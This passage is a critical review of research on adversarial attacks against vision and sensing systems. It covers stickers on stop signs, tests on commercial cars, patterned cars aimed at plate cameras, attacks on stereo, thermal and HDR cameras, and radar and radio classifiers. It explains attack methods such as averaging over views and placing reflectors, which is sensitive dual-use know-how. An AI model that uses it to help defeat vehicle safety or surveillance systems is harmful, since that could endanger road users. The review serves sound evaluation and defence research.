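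If a perturbed image of a dog looks like a bird to most people, a network that classifies it as a bird has arguably made no mistake. A robustness test still counts this as an error because it uses the original image's label. This hardly matters for weak models, since perturbations made against them rarely resemble anything, but it matters more as models improve.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure the problem on CIFAR-10. Their best network had a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 73.71%, leaving 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified. Three people labelled all 2,629 attacked images and then the clean versions, rating their confidence each time as high or low. On average they were 25% less accurate on the attacked images, and gave the original label to about 64% of them.

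GPT-4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, served as a fourth rater. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule left 727 invalid images, and for 39% of them the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, as with a horse that had come to look like a different animal. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

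Bartoldson and colleagues did not show people the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly. They assumed that people would get all of these right too, and so estimated human accuracy at 90.46% on the whole set. This is close to the ceiling predicted by their scaling laws for adversarial training, which they take as support for both the estimate and the scaling laws. But if people misread 2% of the untested images, the estimate would fall to about 89%. The study also had only three participants, all from the research team. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognize even before an attack.

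| Images counted | Best network | People (estimated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.75 points |
| The 9,273 left after removing invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy by almost six points and the estimate of human accuracy by six. The gap between them stays at about 17 points, so bad labels don't explain why the network does worse than people.

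They do make robust accuracy harder to interpret as a score out of 100. On this set, a network could exceed 92.7% only by giving the original label to pictures in which the raters couldn't reliably find it. The ceiling also varies between models, because each attack is computed on the model under test and produces different images. Attacks on a more robust model probably produce more pictures whose content has really changed. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest having people check the images and dropping the invalid ones, which would be more accurate but would require new human judgements for new models or attacks.

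### Whether robust networks sort images as people do

The results on robust networks could suggest that adversarial training gives a network something like human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), using images on which robust networks disagree.

Researchers paired four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in every possible way. For each pair, they gave the two networks different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until, with high confidence, one network classified the resulting image as a lion and the other classified it as a race car. The generator had been trained on ImageNet photographs, so the images contained object-like forms instead of static. The researchers kept 1,008 images. Sixty people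 each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two labels with no time limit, and each image was judged by ten people.

| What predicts a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images built to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images built using the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
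| Another single participant | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other participants who saw the image | 85.0% to 86.8% |

In the first row, the average over the four networks had to be 50%, because exactly one network matches the person whenever two networks give opposite answers and the person must choose between them. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated observers whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network agreed with them about 86% of the time. None of the four networks came close to that level of agreement with people, even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

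The 17 additional networks are better evidence of a general difference between networks and people, because nobody used them to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with each other, and their agreement with one another was just as low (67.2%). Among these networks, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those more accurate under attack agreed more with people.

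One objection is that the comparison favours people. The search was for images that divide robust networks, and those images may well be difficult for similar networks too, but nobody searched for images that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have their own weaknesses, which nobody has a practical way to find. The study also has no comparison with ordinary networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training makes categories less human. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

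This is consistent with the findings of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its answer the same within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't specify where "lion" should end and "race car" begin farther away. A network can therefore use some of the same cues as people near ordinary photographs and still place its category boundaries differently farther from them.

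### Human likeness and robustness across many models

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) asked whether more human-like models resist attacks better. They compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, which compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour and also measures performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They attacked every model with AutoAttack, using budgets of at most 1/255.

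Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant link at the larger ones. Scores on many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robust accuracy at larger budgets. The average score on the engineering tasks explained the most variation, up to 27%.

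A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, and most of these involved texture. Hoak and colleagues describe them as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but several measure how often a model goes by shape when the two conflict, as in the picture of a cat with elephant skin. On those benchmarks, greater use of shape was correlated with robustness. The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations can't show that making a model more human-like would make it more robust.

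### Changes that anyone can see

People also have an advantage when the alteration is obvious. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on visible changes, including coloured geometric masks, colour shifts and artistic versions of objects, made without gradients or a size limit. The attack success rate, averaged over the types of change, ranged from about 50% for ResNet-50 to 10.3% for the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million selected pictures without labels. When they fitted model size and data size together, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate by about 12.5 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by only about 0.5.

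The comparison with people covered only five of the models. Six participants sorted pictures into ten easily distinguished classes, with 25 pictures at each of four mask strengths and no time limit. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength, while even the best models were only about 87% accurate under the heaviest mask. One of these was a ResNet-50 that the group had trained further on masked pictures, and its accuracy was much closer to people's than the ordinary version's was. Models trained this way also handled new mask shapes, but not new colours.

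The human figure is approximate because it comes from six people and 25 pictures per level. The test applied the same mask to every picture, so it does not measure robust accuracy.

The newest models also make visual mistakes on unaltered pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures and some without. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The models scored between 98.5% and 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to be right every time, including on close variants of the question.

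Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it can't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by establishing, without reference to model performance, that people can answer its 2,876 visual questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in models. These errors occur without an attacker, which makes it hard to argue that current models already see as reliably as people except under deliberate attack.

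## Whether the effect survives cameras, distance and motion

A change to a physical object misleads a network only if it survives every stage between the scene and the network's input. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks would work outside a carefully arranged photograph. They can work, but success against one research model does not reliably predict success against a commercial product.

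### What a physical object has to withstand

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the obstacles to fooling a classifier with an altered road sign. The sign's distance and angle from the camera change continuously as a car approaches. Light and weather vary, and the sign or lens may be dirty. The attacker can't alter the background, whereas digital attacks usually change the whole image. A camera may not register a very faint change, so physical perturbations have to be stronger than digital ones. Printers also reproduce colours imperfectly. A car takes many pictures of each sign and will probably combine several before acting, so the attack has to work repeatedly.

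Kurakin and colleagues had shown that altered pictures can survive printing and a phone camera, but only in photographs taken nearly straight on. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the effect of distance. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the sheets were so small, this is like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. The table shows how often YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene, detected a stop sign.

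| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 57% | 29% |
| Many-step attack | 29% | 27% |
| Search for the smallest change | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres the attacks made no visible difference. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the camera losing the detail of the fine-grained perturbations. Suppose a pattern brightens one pixel by 8 levels, darkens the next by 8, and so on. From twice as far away, the camera merges each pair into one pixel and the changes cancel. A coarser pattern, which brightens two pixels and then darkens two, would survive. FGSM produced coarser patterns against a separate traffic-sign classifier, and those patterns worked better from farther away. At 1.5 metres YOLO detected 7% of the signs with these patterns, compared with 30% of unaltered ones.

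The main result is weaker than it looks, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to show any effect. The group also used attacks designed for a single fixed picture. They asked whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions, and suggested that, if not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

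### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such examples exist. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for one alteration that works on average over many random views:

maximise E₍t∼T₎ [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and T is a range of transformations, such as rotations and changes in distance or lighting. Each t is a transformation drawn at random from T, and E is the average over these draws. P is the network's confidence in the attacker's chosen label, d measures how different the two versions look after the transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

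At every step, the search draws new transformations and averages the slopes across them. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the score for the chosen label by 3 in a close view but lowers it by 1 in each of four other views. An attack on the close view alone would brighten the pixel, but EOT would darken it because the average over all five views is (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2. Attackers use the same idea when they average over several surrogate models.

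For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering the object in a random pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of colors on the object's surface plus a constant, so the search can calculate how to change the surface pattern.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels, first in simulation and then with two 3D-printed objects.

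| Test | Views of each item | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered pictures | 1,000 simulated | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 altered objects in simulation | 100 simulated | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The network correctly identified the unaltered printed copies every time, so changes of viewpoint and camera noise don't protect a network by themselves. But the evidence covers only two printed objects, and the attackers had full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

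### Stickers on a stop sign

An adversarial patch alters only one region of an object but can change the pixels there a great deal. The usual ℓ∞ budget is of little use for a patch, which is meant to be visible while leaving the object recognisable to people. In one early example, Eykholt and colleagues put a single sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception v3 labelled the oven "phone" in nine of ten test pictures.

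The same study produced the best-known physical attack, on a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers, one on American signs (91% accurate) and one on German signs with American stop signs added (95.7%). Their search averaged over views, as EOT does, but also used real photographs of signs because simulation can miss subtle physical effects. The sticker versions looked like graffiti or abstract art, which people are used to seeing on signs. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier read the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

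| Alteration | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sign poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The still photographs covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from about 1.5 to 12 metres and up to 60° to the side. For the moving test, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, filmed it with a phone and classified every tenth frame.

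These high rates come from a fairly easy version of the problem, in which the researchers knew the classifiers' parameters and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures more randomly, the abstract stickers produced the intended speed limit only 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Some of the successes were also narrow. In one photograph, the American classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

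A car also has to find the sign before it can classify it. In October 2017 Lu's group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which reviews the dispute, confirms that the stickers had failed against the leading detectors of the time. A detector's box around the sign is never very exact, so the pattern reaches the later stages of the network slightly shifted or stretched. Two months after that reply, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) described their own examples that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Some were physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large.

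Tracking an object from frame to frame also makes attacks harder, since one misread frame may not matter. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking had this effect in driving systems, but that carefully made examples still reliably deceived the detectors.

### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using signs that consistently misled a car on real roads. Other groups also tested single vehicles. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues asked whether such results hold for commercial cars in general.

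The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, for a total of five combinations of car and sign. For each combination, the researchers tried to hide the sign from the car using three published methods, each with two surrogate models. They ran each of these 30 tests three times.

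| Attack method | Transfer success in the original paper | Tests in which it hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| A method from 2019, "SIB" | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| A method from 2022, "FTE" | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The method with the best published record never worked. The two successful attacks each worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The 6.67% average would therefore do little to reassure a buyer of that car, while a buyer of one of the others might reasonably ignore the 51.6%.

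The group tested only at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. None of the original methods had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. The rebuilt versions of two methods came close to the published white-box success rates, and the third did better than the original, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car sold by the brands concerned, whichever system it used.

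### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that one likely reason for the low success rate is that some cars store a detected sign after it is out of view. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there until they passed the spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

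With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed every time the car might detect it. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of ten such moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there becomes easier, because one false detection is enough. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of being detected at each of the ten moments would succeed about 65% of the time.

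Earlier papers usually averaged success over frames or distances, which hides this difference. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some attacks, which had been published as about 50% to 90%. When they accounted for the car's memory, the rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Sign memory can't fully explain the gap, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed twice has it. Differences between the surrogate and commercial models probably explain some of the gap, as they do for other black-box attacks.

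### The patterned car at DEF CON

A demonstration in August 2026 also had a weaker result than first reports suggested. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to stop surveillance software from recognising people and vehicles. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, he presented a test in which a Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns drove past a number-plate camera made by Flock, an American surveillance company. "We proved it was effective," he said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He also said he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns had beaten all 11 open-source detection programs he had tried.

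Fooling eleven programs with a different pattern for each is easier than fooling them all with one pattern. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that a pattern that fools one model often fails on others, and that he was still looking for one that works on many.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gave a fuller account of the test in September. The camera recognised the plain car with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

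Carscoops describes no trial in which a plain covering hid the same parts of the car, so there is no way to tell whether the computed pattern fooled the software or whether a car without visible windows looks less like a car. The experiments on hurried viewers used upside-down perturbations as this kind of control. The patterned car was also very easy for people to notice.

Even a pattern that works may not work for long. In the post *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) warned that a new version of the software could undo the clothing's effect, and that people might mistakenly rely on it. A wearer would have no way of knowing when the clothing had stopped working.

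### When the camera itself gets the scene wrong

In the attacks on signs and cars, the camera worked properly. Its picture showed a stop sign with stickers on it, but the learned model misread the picture. Other attacks exploit the way a sensor forms its picture or measures distance, so the model receives false information. A person at the scene would still see an obstacle that someone looking only at the camera's output might miss. Making the model more robust to small pixel changes therefore won't necessarily help against these attacks.

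The two kinds of physical attack can't always be told apart from outside. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks by whether they target a system's data, model or input, and both kinds reach the system through its input. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes an intermediate case, in which the sticker goes on the camera instead of the object but its pattern exploits the learned model.

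#### Stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways, since near objects shift more than distant ones. In an invented camera, the distance in metres might be 60 divided by the shift in pixels. A shift of 10 pixels then means 6 metres. If the object has a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, a shift of 8 or 12 fits almost as well as 10, and the camera may report 7.5 or 5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this ambiguity as

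C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is how badly the two pictures match at point x for a shift of d, s is the spacing of the pattern and n is any whole number.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the depth error. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. They also demonstrated the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h, but only in simulation.

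The patterns affected two classical matching programs, three deep-learning models and a system that combined stereo with lidar, so the fault doesn't come from machine learning alone. It can also occur without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that stripes on a fence or other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error, and quotes the project's leader, Sara Rampazzi, calling it a safety problem.

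Not every repeating pattern has this effect. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern left the estimated distance at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, and the researchers had to optimise the pattern to get a useful attack. The 20-metre error is the largest shift on one camera and is weak evidence of what an arbitrary striped object would do.

#### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record differences in heat, which helps cars detect pedestrians at night or in fog. Their raw images have up to 65,536 levels of intensity, which the camera normally reduces to 256 before passing the image to a detector. If it spreads those 256 levels evenly over the range of temperatures in view, a pedestrian 5 degrees warmer than the background stands out by 64 levels in a scene that spans 20 degrees. If something much hotter stretches the range to 200 degrees, the same pedestrian stands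 out by only about 6. Cameras use more elaborate conversions to avoid this, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found in *The Heat is On* that common ones behave almost like the simple conversion in some ordinary driving scenes.

The work, presented at NDSS in February 2026, includes results from three thermal cameras. A heat source in the scene lowered the mean average precision of pedestrian detectors by 50%. This score reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are wrong. For models that combined thermal and ordinary images, the drop was 45%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed as many as 100% of the pedestrians. In other tests, the cameras showed obstacles that weren't there, with a success rate of up to 91%. Some of these false obstacles remained for minutes after the attack ended because the camera's regular recalibration had stored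 a trace of the heat.

Attackers can target the learned model in a thermal system too. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested patterned patches worn by pedestrians against YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO adapted to infrared pictures. The patches hid the wearer in every test from 4.8 to 6 metres, in more than 85% of tests at 8.4 metres, and in 92.59% overall. The effect weakened with distance because the wearer became smaller in the picture and the fine contrasts blurred, much as happened with the A4 stop signs of 2017. A car at 40 km/h covers 8.4 metres in about three quarters of a second, so these tests give little evidence about whether a car would detect the pedestrian earlier, when there is still time to brake.

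According to the survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), patches require less knowledge of how the camera works than the other approach but more control over the scene, and the two call for different defences. *The Heat is On* proposes changes to the camera's processing to address the faults there. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that these changes cut the loss in mean average precision from 50% to 4% and removed all the false obstacles in their outdoor tests.

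#### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas by taking several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merging them, a form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. In one test in *SoK* (2024), a survey of security in car cameras, a bright light aimed at the camera prevented a detector from finding a stop sign 10 metres away. With HDR switched on, the detector found the sign again.

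That light was steady, and merging works only if the lighting stays the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used pulsed light to break this assumption in tests on eight cameras, without access to their software. Compared with steady light, the pulses made 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of frames from a Wyze security camera extremely dark. The Wyze camera also switched to its low-visibility response in all ten trials, but never under steady light or randomly timed flashes. Those controls are good evidence that the timing of the light mattered, not just its brightness. Other cameras reacted differently, some with glare or overexposure.

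There is much less evidence of an effect on driving. Domeke and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked set-up. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the display stopped showing the planned path. They don't claim to know which part of OpenPilot caused this, and the car never had to steer or brake. In simulation, the attack was strongest in dim surroundings, at short range and when the attacker's light pointed almost straight at the camera, conditions that an approaching car would meet only briefly.

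The group also tested a defence that discards an exposure when it doesn't fit the others. It identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, rejected no clean ones, and cut the median error in brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%. They ran it on their own merging software with three exposures of night scenes, so its performance inside a commercial camera is still unknown.

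## Radar, radio, satellite and medical sensing

*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) argues that radar images are often adversarial by nature. It gives the example of a bridge whose echoes reach the radar by more than one route. Each route can produce its own bright line, so someone used to photographs might count several narrow bridges, although nobody has altered the image.

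An adversarial example is supposed to leave a person's answer unchanged, but few people can identify a vehicle in a radar image, and nobody can read a radio waveform at sight. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, describes the perceptibility of a perturbation as "machine defined, not human defined". Researchers therefore need another standard. In radar, the correct label is the object that was imaged, so a tank with reflectors beside it should still be labelled a tank. An altered radio signal must still deliver its message to the intended receiver. In medicine, a specialist's reading or a later test can settle the diagnosis.

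Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that people who struggle to interpret radar images will probably rely on software, and that an attacker has less need to keep the alteration subtle. The relevant limit is therefore what someone could change in the scene or the signal, rather than a budget of a few brightness levels.

The evidence comes from three kinds of test. A digital test alters a finished image or recording on a computer. A simulated test adds something to a modelled scene or signal and calculates what the sensor would record. A measured test uses a real sensor to record a real alteration. Measured tests are rare in these fields.

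### How echoes become an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) measures distance by timing its echoes. Each pulse travels to an object and back at the speed of light c, so an object at distance r returns an echo after a delay of

τ = 2r / c

An echo from 5,000 metres away arrives after about 33 microseconds, and one from 30 centimetres farther away arrives 2 nanoseconds later.

An echo's delay can't separate two objects at the same distance, so the radar also uses its own motion. At 9.6 GHz, the waves are about 3.1 centimetres long. Each time the distance to an object changes by half a wavelength, the echo's phase (its position in the wave's cycle) shifts by a full cycle. Objects at different points along the flight path produce different sequences of phases as the radar passes. Software uses these sequences to calculate how much of the echo came from each point on the ground, which gives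 the brightness of each pixel.

Every pixel in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image depends on many pulses, and a bright object spills over into neighbouring pixels in a characteristic pattern. Attacks such as PGD don't account for this. They might brighten one pixel, darken the next and leave a third alone, creating an image that no arrangement of objects may be able to produce. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) adds that noise and filtering in the radar's processing can disrupt very small perturbations.

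In digital tests, radar networks are about as fragile as networks for photographs. The 2025 study with the bridge example attacked five networks that were almost perfect on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. None withstood a budget of 1/255. Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 70% and 90% at that budget, but it almost completely failed at 3/255. These results show that the networks are vulnerable, but not that anyone could exploit this without access to the image file.

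### Attacks limited to possible echoes

To get closer to a real scene, Peng and colleagues let the attacker add only echoes that simple shapes could produce. They used a standard model in which the total echo is a sum over separate reflectors:

E(f, φ) = Σ Eᵢ(f, φ)

Here f is the radar frequency, φ is the viewing angle and Eᵢ is the echo from reflector i. Each reflector has at most seven parameters, including its position, its brightness and how its echo varies with frequency and angle. An attacker who adds three reflectors can therefore choose at most 21 values, compared with 16,384 for one who changes the pixels of a 128 × 128 image.

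In simulation on MSTAR, adding one reflector misled eight networks 53.7% of the time on average. The rate rose to 77.1% with two reflectors and 87.2% with three. Training a network on digital pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against the reflectors, but training on simulated reflectors raised robust accuracy by more than 40 points on average. A radar tool that resists small pixel changes may therefore still be easy to fool with a change that could occur in a scene.

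Lemeire and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach. It assumes that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. It can also put a reflector in the radar shadow behind a vehicle, where a real object would return no echo because no pulse reaches it.

Their own simulation drops the assumption about the angle. It searches for one arrangement of reflectors R that works on average over N views of the same vehicle, much as expectation over transformation does for cameras:

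maximise (1/N) Σₙ loss( f( Oₙ(S) + Oₙ(R) ), y )

Oₙ(S) is the original MSTAR image from view n, Oₙ(R) is the calculated image of the reflectors from the same view, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. For each reflector, the group calculated fifteen routes a pulse can take between its surfaces, then processed the echo in the same steps as a real radar signal.

With four reflectors, the attack fooled AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, on 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly. This is an average over the ten vehicle types, each viewed from all around. Reflectors with random positions and orientations but the same all-round coverage fooled it only 7.4% of the time, so extra bright spots don't explain the result. The attack's success rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. An arrangement computed on AConvNet also fooled another network, AlexNet,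 76.9% of the time.

When the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector worked up to 99.2% of the time, but the group tested it on the same image used to design it. When the angle was uncertain by 45°, the rate was 47.3%. Earlier simulations correspond to the known-angle case, so their high success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do against a radar on an unknown path.

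The 69.1% success rate depends on several simplifications. The simulation ignores echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it never lets the vehicle block a reflector from view. MSTAR has no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers had to choose how bright the reflectors would look beside the vehicles. MSTAR's images of each vehicle type show a single scene, and the search used a view about every 10°, so most test views were within a few degrees of one used in the search. With a view every 90°, success fell to 37.0%. The result therefore gives little idea of how well the same arrangement would work on another vehicle of that type in another field. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system.

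### What radar networks recognise in MSTAR

Much of this research relies on MSTAR, a dataset that the US military released in the late 1990s. Its images show vehicles on a single grass field. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much a modern network relies on the vehicles themselves by training and testing it on whole images, on images with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle, and on images with the vehicle blanked out. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

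| Accuracy when the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Only the background | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Shaya obtained the 73.3% after removing the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The ground differs between vehicle types, and the network learns these differences, much as the pneumonia models learned to recognise the hospital. In new scenes the background misled the network, and removing it raised accuracy by eight points.

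Researchers have known about the problem in MSTAR since 2004. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that the similar backgrounds in MSTAR's training and test images normally hide it. Training on more radar data didn't solve it either. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR backgrounds alone and only 16.8% on whole images from new ATRNet-STAR scenes.

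Viewing angle also matters. Average accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 57% when the steepness of the radar's view differed by 15° from the nearest angle in training, 39% when it differed by 30°, and 26% when it differed by 45°. Spreading the same amount of training data over more angles didn't help.

These findings make the attack results harder to interpret. A network trained on MSTAR may rely partly on the grass, and a reflector could mislead it by disturbing that cue instead of the vehicle's signature. A network that used only the vehicle might be easier or harder to mislead. The new-scene accuracy of 22.8% also shows that a change of surroundings can lower accuracy about as much as a deliberate attack.

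### Ships seen from above

Satellite radar often has to find objects as well as classify them. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked a YOLO detector on 100 overhead radar images of ships. Their patch subtracts a computed pattern from the bright area of the ship, so the ship looks dimmer but keeps most of its structure.

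The detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9% to 37.2%. The share of ships it missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from about one per 23 images to about one per image. The best of three earlier patch methods lowered mean average precision only to 64.0%. That comparison favours the new method, because Zhang and colleagues used the known position of each ship to place their own patch but placed the others at random.

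This evidence is digital, despite the phrase "physically realizable" in the title. The researchers suggest that a jamming signal could produce the same effect in the radar's echoes, but they didn't simulate or transmit one. They also report no test that dimmed the ships by the same amount without a computed pattern, so some ships may have been missed because they were too faint, not because of the pattern.

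### Radio signals that must still deliver their message

Radio provides one of the few measured tests of adversarial examples. A transmitter encodes bits by varying a wave's amplitude, phase or frequency, and the method it uses is called its modulation. A modulation classifier identifies this method from the received signal, for instance so that an eavesdropper can decode the signal. The attacker may be the sender, who wants to fool the eavesdropper's classifier while still getting the message to the intended receiver.

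Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, therefore judge an attack by its bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong. In a simple scheme, the sender transmits +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and the receiver checks only the sign. A perturbation of at most 0.3 can lower +1 to 0.7, which the receiver still reads as a one, but a classifier that relies on the exact shape of the signal may change its answer. The perturbation also makes the receiver more prone to errors, because noise now has to shift the value by only 0.7 instead of 1 to flip the sign.

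Flowers and colleagues express the perturbation budget as a ratio of powers. A perturbation 10 decibels below the signal has a tenth of the signal's power and about 32% of its amplitude. According to Wong and colleagues, two studies found that FGSM with this budget completely evaded a modulation classifier. Those tests were digital and assumed direct access to the classifier's input.

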